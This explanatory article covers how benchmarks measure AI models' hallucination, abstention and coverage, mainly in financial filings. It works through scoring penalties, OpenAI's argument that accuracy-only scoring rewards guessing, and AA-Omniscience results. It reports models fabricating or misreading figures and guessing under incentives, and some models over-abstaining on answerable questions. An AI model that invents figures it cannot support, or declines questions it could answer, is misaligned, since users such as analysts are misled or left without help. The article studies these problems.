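# Hallucination resistance and coverage: measuring whether AI models decline or invent answers, with financial question answering as the main case

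## What do hallucination resistance and coverage mean?

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Hallucination resistance is the model's tendency to decline a question rather than invent an answer when it can't answer correctly. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, correctly or not. Improving one can reduce the other, because a model that declines more often may give fewer false answers but may also withhold correct ones. Finance is a hard setting for both because an invented profit figure looks just like a real one.

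Suppose an analyst gives a model a company's quarterly report and asks for operating income, the profit after the costs of running the business but before interest and tax. The file is missing the page with the income statement.

The model may still give the correct figure, either because it saw the number in training or because it can work it out from another table in the file. A number that follows from the file is a grounded answer, meaning one that the supplied documents support. A number recalled from training is not grounded even if it is right, and the analyst cannot check it against the file. The model may also give a wrong figure, which is a fabricated figure if neither the file nor the model's knowledge supports it. Or the model may offer part of what the analyst wanted, or a substitute, and label it as such. For example, it may say that the quarterly figure is not in the file but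 that operating income for the previous full year was $412 million. Without that label, the $412 million would be a wrong answer to a question about the quarter. Finally, the model may abstain, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge or evidence.

Published tests sort responses more coarsely. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) divides responses to questions with a single right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses four grades. When a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. "Partially correct" here refers to precision, and the analyst's labelled substitute has no obvious place in either scheme. However,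 prompts in some financial systems request something like it. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating models that answers questions about filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One of its prompts tells the model to state explicitly when a requested fact is absent and to list the missing items that prevent an answer.

It is also not always clear whether a reply counts as an abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, describes partial abstention, as when a model says that it cannot answer and then suggests what the answer might be. Jackson and colleagues reserve "not attempted" for replies that give no answer, so a hedged guess that turns out false would presumably count as incorrect. The grading prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) does not count direct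 answers without sufficient caveats as abstentions, which leaves room to count a heavily hedged guess as one. The same reply can therefore be an error in one test and an abstention in another, which makes coverage figures from different tests hard to compare.

### Why an answer may be out of reach

A model may never have learned the fact it is asked for. Researchers at OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of their colleague Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. Jackson and colleagues test this kind of ignorance in isolation by asking models 6,000 questions on 42 topics without giving them documents or a search tool. They instruct the models to answer only when confident.

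When a model answers from documents, the figure may exist but be missing from the pages it was given, however well it reads them. This is the analyst's problem, and *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) reproduces it closely in a benchmark called Filing-Evidence. Each of the 1,000 questions names an item, a company and a period and comes with three pages. For 125 questions, the figure is on none of the three pages, and the correct response is "not found". Nandula counts invented figures on those 125 questions separately from wrong answers to the other 875, which separates making up a number from misreading one.

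The question may also leave out information needed to answer it. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" This Indian mutual fund has two versions with the same portfolio but different fees. Over the same three years, the Direct version returned 14.72% a year and the Regular version 13.97%, a difference of about 29,300 rupees on an investment of one million. Both figures are correct. A search or a fuller file might fill the other gaps, but only the user can say which version they hold. According to the paper, the assistant should answer for the user's own situation if it knows it; otherwise it should state the basis it used and name the alternatives. It should ask only when it has no basis at all, and decline when the data cannot answer the question.

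Yadav and colleagues call it frame collapse when an assistant silently picks one reading. They distinguish this from hallucination because the number is real, but the two can overlap. In one of their tests, the question was about the net inflow of money into a category of funds, and the model received a record whose "growth" field held the month's change in assets. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reported the value in that field, 84,955 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), as the net inflow. The true inflow was 29,329 crore. Although the model didn't fabricate the figure, its statement was false, so it hallucinated by the definition above.

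Abstention in all these cases differs from refusing a harmful request. Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for both. In their framework, a model should abstain when the query is unanswerable, when its confidence is too low, or when an answer would conflict with human values, such as by compromising safety or privacy. That broad definition suits a survey of all the reasons a model might abstain, but it would make a measure of hallucination resistance less accurate. A model that refuses to explain how to launder money may be able to explain it correctly, so its refusal is not evidence of how it responds when it lacks the answer.

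### Accuracy, coverage and accuracy when attempted

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, each with a correct answer. Model A answers all 100 and gets 60 right. Model B abstains on 40 and gets 54 of the other 60 right.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | answers given ÷ all questions | 100% | 60% |
| Accuracy | correct answers ÷ all questions | 60% | 54% |
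| Accuracy when attempted | correct answers ÷ answers given | 60% | 90% |

A has higher accuracy, but B has much higher accuracy when attempted. Accuracy is the product of the other two rows (for B, 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54), and B falls behind because it answers only 60% of the questions. A gave 40 wrong answers and B gave 6, so which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Someone who checks every figure may prefer A, but someone who pastes figures straight into a valuation probably wants B.

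B may have declined some questions it could have answered correctly, which is called over-abstention, but the totals alone do not show how many. Suppose A and B are the same model, except that B is instructed to abstain when unsure, and that this instruction does not change the answers B still gives. Then 54 of A's 60 correct answers are to questions B attempted, and the other 6 are to questions among the 40 B declined. By abstaining, B avoided 34 wrong answers and lost 6 correct ones. If A and B are different models, this subtraction does not work. B might have answered none of the 40 correctly, or many of them, and a tester would have to make it answer them to find out.

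OpenAI published results for a real pair like this, two of its 2025 models tested on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini slightly ahead, which shows how such rankings reward guessing. Accuracy when attempted is about 24% for o4-mini (24 of 99) and 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini (22 of 48), so even the more cautious model got more than half of its attempted answers wrong.

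Research on selective prediction, in which a system may pass on any input, expresses the same quantities as probabilities. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, define a selector g(x) that equals 1 if the system answers question x and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is then φ = P(g(x) = 1). Selective risk is the expected loss over the answers given:

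R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g(x) = 1]

Here f(x) is the system's answer, y is the correct one and ℓ is the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R is the error rate among attempted answers, and accuracy when attempted is 1 − R. For Model B, R is 0.10. The selector is usually a threshold on an uncertainty score, and the system answers only when the score is at or below it. A stricter threshold reduces coverage, and it also reduces risk if the score tends to be higher on questions the model would get wrong. If the score is unrelated to correctness, a stricter threshold removes right and wrong answers in about equal proportion, so R stays about the same.

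Hallucination resistance concerns only the questions a model cannot get right, so none of the three metrics in the table measures it directly. Benchmarks therefore also use metrics such as a hallucination rate or a net score of right minus wrong answers.

### Company filings and retrieval

Much of the testing in finance uses two reports that US public companies file with the SEC, the 10-K and the 10-Q. The 10-K is the annual report and includes audited financial statements. The 10-Q is shorter and contains unaudited statements, and companies file it after each of the first three quarters of their financial year. No 10-Q covers the fourth quarter, so a reader who wants that quarter's operating income may have to subtract the nine-month figure from the full-year figure. According to the SEC's guide for investors, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, Item 8 of the 10-K contains the income statement, balance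 sheet and cash flow statement, with explanatory notes, and Item 7 gives management's account of the results. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace the three 10-Qs with a single report on a new Form 10-S, due after the first half of the financial year, according to PLI's *SEC Proposes Rules to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026). Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still described this as a proposal in late November.

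A line item is one named row of a statement, such as revenue or operating income. The row usually holds several numbers, one for each reporting period, and it is easy to pick the wrong one. In a Bank of America 10-Q that Nandula used, the row for net change in derivatives reads −1,496, 636, −2,874 and 3,145. The question asked for the nine months ended September 30, 2025, and the correct figure was $3,145 million. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, gave −2,874, which is from another column. An automatic checker passed the answer because the model had quoted the row accurately and the row contained that number.

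Units cause similar errors. Financial statements often print amounts in thousands or millions, with the unit given only once, in a heading. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI agents on SEC filings and found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had read a column of dollars as thousands, so that $542 became $0.54 million. A model can also give a figure for the wrong company or group. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reported that the Point72 group of investment firms held 256 shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive, but that was one member firm's holding, and the group held 2,854,645. Companies may also publish measures that depart from the standard US accounting rules, such as an adjusted profit alongside the official one. A model that returns the adjusted figure without labelling it has answered a different question, even though the number is real.

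Filings are long, so systems usually rely on retrieval, which means they look up passages that seem relevant and give the model only those. Zhu and colleagues cut 2,163 documents into 41,726 passages. Their agents write up to six search queries, and each query returns the five passages that rank highest on a keyword-matching formula. The model then quotes the lines it needs, chooses units and formulas, and writes a short report. In a separate trial with template queries, searches of this size found every necessary passage for only 57% of the questions, and for 10% of the questions about an investment manager's three largest holdings.

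The model may therefore not see a page that the company filed. "Not found" is then the right answer for the passages supplied, but the analyst still lacks a figure that exists. Nandula grades against the pages shown, so "not found" is correct, while Zhu and colleagues grade against the filings themselves. They call an explicit non-answer a refusal and count it as correct when the reference answer is "not reported". In their test, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused 17.4% and 17.8% of the requested fields, compared with 3.3% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Because pass rates depend on which values each agent states, Zhu and colleagues report coverage alongside accuracy and do not rank the agents.

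## Why does scoring by accuracy reward guessing?

Most benchmarks exist to rank models, usually by accuracy, which gives both a wrong answer and an abstention a score of 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this scoring favours models that guess and helps explain why hallucination persists although researchers know many ways to reduce it. The article appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, after a first version in September 2025. Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang did the work at OpenAI, whose models these benchmarks rank, and their co-author Santosh Vempala is at Georgia Tech.

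### Guessing never loses

Suppose a model is asked for the birthday of someone it knows nothing about. OpenAI points out that a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" is certain to score nothing. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that guesses would give about 27 correct birthdays and 9,973 wrong ones. A scoreboard that shows only accuracy would rank it above a model that always answered "I don't know."

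The same holds for any question with a right answer. Abstaining always scores 0, but at least one plausible reply has some chance of being correct, so its expected score is above 0. Search tools don't change this, because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search finds no clear answer.

Scoring by accuracy can encourage guessing even if a model is unaware of the scoring, because developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, architectures and algorithms. If a change makes a model abstain more and its accuracy drops, the change seems to have made the model worse, even if most of the answers it removed were false.

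### What a penalty changes

The standard remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, does this, for example, and earlier versions of the American SAT did too. Candidates know the rule in advance, so they can work out when a guess is worthwhile.

Say a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the probability of being right is p, an answer earns p − (1 − p)L on average. Answering beats abstaining when that is above 0:

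p − (1 − p)L > 0

p(1 + L) > L

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. The table gives t for the four penalties that Kalai and colleagues use. It also gives scores for Models A and B, which appeared in the earlier 100-question example.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Model A (60 right, 40 wrong) | Model B (54 right, 6 wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 54 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 48 |
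| 3 | 0.75 | −60 | 36 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −300 | 0 |

A scores higher than B only while L is below about 0.18. At L = 9, B scores 0, the same as a model that declines every question, because exactly 90% of its answers are right and the threshold t is 90%. A model's total is above 0 only if its accuracy when attempted is higher than t.

Kalai and colleagues mostly describe the same rule from the other side: a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention earns t. If "I don't know" earns three-quarters of a point, guessing pays only above 75%. The two versions rank models identically, since one is a rescaling of the other. (The September 2025 version from OpenAI prints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. This is a slip, as 0.75/0.25 is 3.)

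The right penalty depends on the use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. The net score sets L = 1, so it suits some uses but is too lenient or too strict for others.

The rule also depends on the model having a decent estimate of p. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which trains and tests models on a rescaled version of the rule, points out that an incentive to abstain doesn't tell a model how likely it is to be right. At L = 3, a model that is 90% confident but right only half the time will keep answering and lose an average of one point per question.

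### How popular benchmarks treated abstention

In June 2025 Kalai and colleagues reviewed the ten benchmarks used by four influential leaderboards. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA, a multiple-choice science exam with no such option, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and SWE-bench, in which a model has to repair real software. SWE-bench gives a faulty repair the same score as an admission of uncertainty.

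WildBench was the exception. Its AI graders score replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, they give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual success rate. This doesn't solve the problem, because a model that gets every question wrong has no calibration error if it states 0% confidence in each answer.

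The survey covers only four leaderboards that were prominent in mid-2025, one of which stopped updating that year. The most established of them, HELM, draws on a collection of hundreds of tests, some of which include questions where "can't be determined" is the correct answer. Specialised tests such as AA-Omniscience separate errors from abstentions. OpenAI argues that the main benchmarks have to change because a few such tests can't offset hundreds that reward guessing.

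### Facts that appear once in training

Rewarding guesses matters because models often lack an answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, produces some errors even if every statement in the text is true. The result concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next item being absent from a sample is approximately the share of the sample made up of items that occur only once. A model can't infer a birthday it has never seen, but if its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, it will still name a date about as often as that text does. The exact bound subtracts two small corrections,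 which total about one percentage point for birthdays with a billion training examples, and a term for any mismatch between the model's probabilities and those frequencies. Country capitals appear many times in the training text, so the bound is uninformative for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

This bound applies to the pretrained model, and later training can teach it to abstain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) goes further and concludes that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. One of its proofs takes any list of computable models and constructs a set of true answers that contradicts each model on at least one question. OpenAI had already offered a counterexample to such claims, a program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't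 know" to everything else.

The disagreement is mostly about definitions. In their proofs, Mohsin and colleagues count any output that differs from the true answer as a hallucination, and in their proof about undecidable problems the model can only output 0 or 1. The proofs show that no model can answer everything correctly, but not that a model has to invent an answer when it could decline.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

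Kalai and colleagues reran OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini (which OpenAI's figures list as gpt-5-thinking-mini). They first gave the models the questions alone, then added an instruction to answer every time.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
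| GPT-5-mini, told to answer | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to answer | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With the plain questions, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but its error rate is 56 points higher. GPT-5-mini scores higher overall if each wrong answer is penalized by more than about 0.08 of a point. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so o4-mini's lead came from guessing more often.

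The same figures show roughly how many correct answers GPT-5-mini missed by abstaining. The instruction to answer cut its abstentions by about 62 percentage points, which added 5.8 points of correct answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones. If its other answers stayed the same, only about one in ten of the answers it had been withholding was right. Both models date from 2025, so these results are better evidence about the scoring than about current models.

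### The experiment with four larger models

The main experiment in Kalai and colleagues tests whether a scoreboard would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In this method, the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. The baseline is the average result of the same two answers without the check.

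The article reports each model's accuracy and net score. Accuracy minus net score is the share of wrong answers, which gives the following results for questions with no scoring rule in the prompt. The last two columns can be off by about a point because the published scores have only two decimals.

| Model | Correct, before → after the check | Wrong, before → after | Abstained, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
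| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

With the check, Gemini 3 Pro gave roughly 820 fewer wrong answers and 430 fewer right ones, so it avoided about two errors for each correct answer lost. GPT-5 avoided about four. But accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave the check out. If wrong answers are penalized, the check raises Gemini 3 Pro's score once the penalty exceeds only about half the credit for a right answer. For the other three models, an even smaller penalty is enough.

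A model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes the check, and a quarter of the answers GPT-5 still gave were wrong. The check also needs three calls to the model instead of one, and the experiment did not adjust for cost.

### Stating the rule in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question, an approach they call an open rubric. They told the model how much credit an abstention would earn and instructed it to abstain if its chance of being right was lower than that. At L = 0, they told it never to abstain. They also changed the check so that, with no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers when they disagreed instead of abstaining.

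The check now helped at every penalty, including zero. At L = 0 the gains were small, from 71% to 73% correct for Gemini 3 Pro and from 50% to 51% for GPT-5. At L = 1, Gemini 3 Pro's net score rose from 46 to 55 points per 100 questions, GPT-5's from 18 to 30, Grok 4's from 22 to 26 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 14 to 17.

The gain at L = 0 shows that a developer no longer has to sacrifice accuracy to use one method that guesses or abstains according to the scoring rule. It is not an argument for abstaining, because the method never abstains at L = 0.

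Stating the rule in the prompt without the check also raised the net score, from 5 to 18 for GPT-5 and from 2 to 22 for Grok 4, but only from 43 to 46 for Gemini 3 Pro. The check alone produced a higher score than the rule alone for Gemini 3 Pro (52) and GPT-5 (28), and about the same score for the other two models.

Abstaining by default lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy. The model declined about a third of the plain questions, and when the prompt told it always to answer, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. If its other answers didn't change, it could have answered more than a quarter of the declined questions correctly, compared with one in ten for GPT-5-mini.

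The models abstained more at L = 3 and L = 9, but not enough. Without the check, all four models scored below 0, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher.

The experiment shows which method would rank higher on a scoreboard, but Kalai and colleagues didn't train any model under either kind of scoring. Developers would plausibly build models that hallucinate less if the main benchmarks changed, but the experiment didn't test this prediction.

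### Do models act on a stated penalty?

An open rubric is useful only if models act on it, and in other tests they mostly did not. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and a set of school mathematics problems. They stated penalties for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100, which should raise the confidence needed to answer from 9% to 99%, but the models hardly changed how often they abstained. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise calls frontier models "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty is only in the prompt, and puts it into the training rewards instead.

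Wang and colleagues also applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. So its stated confidence contained useful information that the model wasn't using. But declining every question would have scored 0, which means the stated confidence was also too high.

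The closest thing to a replication is *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), which used the *Nature* article's wording on small open models. The main set was 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added one line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase reduced abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires models to abstain more when the threshold is stricter.

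Abstention was already above 90%, so it had little room to rise. Moon checked this with four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions, and their abstention rates rose by at most 3.4 points. Another test told the model how likely its answer was to be correct, so it didn't have to estimate this itself, and asked whether to give the answer. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037.

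Kalai and colleagues tested four much larger models, which did abstain more as the stakes rose, so these results don't directly contradict theirs. Size may partly explain the difference, since Moon found that in three model families the larger model responded more when told its chance of being right. Wording also matters, as two paraphrases of the same rule at the same threshold produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A benchmark that states a penalty and reports only how often models abstain could therefore be measuring their reaction to the wording. It would need to vary the penalty and check that the models' decisions change accordingly.

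Moon also tried having a separate program decide whether to release the model's answers. The program used questions with known answers to correct the model's estimate of how likely it was to be right, and released an answer only if the corrected estimate was above the threshold. At t = 0.5, it released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models had answered only 7%. But when the correction was based on one set of trivia questions, the program did worse on another set at t = 0.75 than it would have by declining every question.

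### Users who state no penalty, and answers that hedge

An analyst who asks for operating income doesn't specify that a wrong figure would do nine times as much harm as a right one would do good. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated confidence threshold are closer to real use, because users rarely give one. Such tests could in principle measure whether a model works out the stakes from the context, but the scorer would have to decide how bad each error is. OpenAI defends stated thresholds as the practical option, because even an arbitrary threshold makes grading objective and one model can be the best at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the penalty.

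That is a good reason to state the rule in a benchmark, but it doesn't settle how a model should behave when nobody states one. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 declined 1% to 7% of the plain questions and got 28% to 47% wrong. A model could learn to follow an open rubric perfectly and still guess like this for the analyst.

The other objection is that sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstained leaves out much of what a careful person would say. "Probably about $410 million, but check the filing" fits none of the three well. The grading also treats a figure that is slightly off the same as one that is off by a factor of a thousand. OpenAI calls the scheme a "false trichotomy" but replies that it at least allows for "I don't know", which right-or-wrong grading doesn't. Attaching a probability to every statement would be more exact but would produce sentences like "I'm 1/365 certain" about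 a birthday. The *Nature* article leaves hedged answers to future work.

Some mistakes aren't visible from the question and reply alone. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model assumes they mean mobiles. The question about the HDFC fund's returns is ambiguous in the same way, and a three-way grader has no category for a reply that asks which version the user holds or states which one it assumed.

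## How do benchmarks score answers, errors and abstentions?

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, already separated errors from abstentions by grading each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. But developers announcing a new model usually quoted only the share of correct answers.

SimpleQA's authors had provided alternatives. One is accuracy when attempted. Another, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy when attempted, which simplifies to:

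F = 2 × correct answers ÷ (all questions + answers given)

On OpenAI's 2025 figures, o4-mini has an F-score of 24% and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 30%, so the more cautious model scores higher. But the F-score still rewards a lot of guessing. Each extra answer adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, that is any chance above about 15%.

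A fixed penalty for wrong answers avoids this. The SimpleQA paper suggested one but left its size open, and Jackson and colleagues set it at one point in AA-Omniscience.

### How AA-Omniscience grades an answer

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. It covers 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences, and the humanities and social sciences. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the 6,000 questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications. It narrowed or dropped ambiguous questions. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The agent also tried the questions on models from several companies to keep the test hard. Jackson and colleagues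 concede that using GPT-5 throughout could favour OpenAI's models.

Each question has a short answer, such as a date, a name or a number. The model works from memory, and the prompt asks for only the answer. The prompt also instructs the model to make clear if it doesn't know or needs more context, because that is better than a wrong answer, but it doesn't specify how much better. A wrong answer loses one point, so answering raises the expected score when the model is more than 50% confident. A model that answers only when it is at least 80% sure follows the prompt equally well but gets a lower score.

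A second model then grades the reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. At launch the grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more closely than the three other models tried. Since August 2026 the grader has been OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Artificial Analysis.

Some examples in the original grading instructions are odd. If a company earned 100 million, an answer of "100.2 million" counts as correct because it matches to the last significant figure. But if the profit was 28 million, "28.1 million" counts as only partially correct because it gives more detail than the reference answer. It is hard to see how one rule could produce both grades. Giving a software version as "1.5" when the reference is "1.5.0" counts as incorrect.

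The instructions also include a reply that admits not knowing who proposed a thought experiment and then names two candidates, one of them right. This counts as not attempted, so a guess that follows an admission of ignorance isn't penalized but can't earn the point.

"Not attempted" covers refusals of any kind, so a model that declines a biology question on safety grounds lowers its hallucination rate.

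Artificial Analysis calculates three main measures from the grades:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions |
| Hallucination rate | incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted) |
| Net score | 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions |

At launch, the net score was called the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 to 100, and partially correct answers and abstentions add nothing to it.

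### One model, three error rates

The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right, so it is very different from an ordinary error rate. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that on the original 6,000 questions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4%, got 67.2% right and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%.

That works out at about 4,032 correct answers, 1,429 wrong ones, 143 partially correct ones and 396 abstentions. The 1,429 wrong answers give three different rates:

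| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that were not correct (the hallucination rate) | 1,429 ÷ 1,968 | 72.6% |
| All questions | 1,429 ÷ 6,000 | 23.8% |
| Answers given | 1,429 ÷ 5,604 | 25.5% |

About one in four of the model's answers are false, but someone who reads "hallucination rate: 73%" may think nearly three in four are. An analyst deciding whether to trust an answer needs the last row. The first row is the closest to hallucination resistance, because it covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly.

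The choice can change which model looks better. The next table uses results from the launch in November 2025. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates, so they are approximate. The fifth column leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of right and wrong answers | Net score |
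|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, but its answers were about as likely to be wrong as GPT-5's. Haiku declined most of the questions it didn't answer correctly, but it answered so few correctly that its wrong answers still outnumbered its right ones. GPT-5 answered many more questions correctly and gave wrong answers to most of the rest.

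Rankings also differed by subject. Jackson and colleagues reported that Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score overall, but GPT-5.1 was ahead in business. The overall score is therefore a weak guide to choosing a model for company facts.

The change in a model's error rate can look larger or smaller depending on whether errors are divided by all responses or only by those that weren't correct. Claude Fable 5 had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, so about 22.0% of all its responses were wrong. The hallucination rate of its successor, Fable 5.1, was nine percentage points higher, but its share of wrong responses rose by only 1.8 points. Its accuracy also rose by 1.8 points, so the two models had the same net score. Fable 5.1 is better if an error does less harm than a right answer does good, and Fable 5 is better if an error does more.

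A model can have a higher hallucination rate without making more errors. Suppose Fable 5.1 had correctly answered all 539 questions on which it abstained or was partially correct. Its accuracy would be 76.2%, and it would still have made 1,429 errors. But its hallucination rate would be 100%, because every response that was not correct would be an error.

It is hard to compare two models by hallucination rate alone when their accuracy differs. Each model's rate covers only the questions it did not answer correctly, and the more accurate model's set is different and probably harder.

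Sometimes all the measures improve together. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by four points. Astra had fewer questions without a correct answer and gave wrong answers to a smaller share of them, so the share of wrong answers among all questions must have fallen by at least 44%.

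### Version 1.1

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with a version of 3,000 questions. It dropped questions that had become too easy, corrected errors and ambiguities, and added new questions. It also removed the 600 questions it had published with the first version, which developers could have used in training. Most models score lower on the new test because its questions are harder, so Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores across versions.

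At the start of November, before Google released Gemini 4 Neon, a different model led on each of three measures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54), followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46). Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%). Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%), followed by Carbon (11%).

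These figures are enough to estimate how Fable 5.1 and Carbon responded. Accuracy minus net score gives the share of wrong answers, so Fable 5.1 got about 22% of the questions wrong. Since it failed 32% of them, its hallucination rate was about 69%. For Carbon, let c be its accuracy. Its wrong answers are 11% of the rest, so:

c − 0.11 × (1 − c) = 0.54

c = 0.65 ÷ 1.11 ≈ 0.59

Carbon therefore got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and it abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 37% or so. Compared with Fable 5.1, it gave up about 9 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided about 17 wrong ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the error penalty, L:

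| Penalty L | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 56 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 |

The order reverses at a penalty of about 0.5, though the published figures are rounded to whole numbers, so the exact value could be from about 0.48 to 0.60. A penalty of 0.5 corresponds to a confidence threshold, as described in the previous section, of about one in three. Fable 5.1 is therefore the better choice for someone who would accept answers with only that chance of being right. For financial figures, where errors usually warrant a larger penalty, Carbon's record is much better. Of the answers graded right or wrong, about 7% of Carbon's were wrong, compared with about 24% of Fable 5.1's.

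Argon's 4% hallucination rate doesn't make it the most useful of the three. Its net score was not in the top three, so it can't have been much above 46. With that score and hallucination rate, Argon got at most about 49% of the questions right. It invented very little but also gave at least nine fewer correct answers per 100 questions than Carbon.

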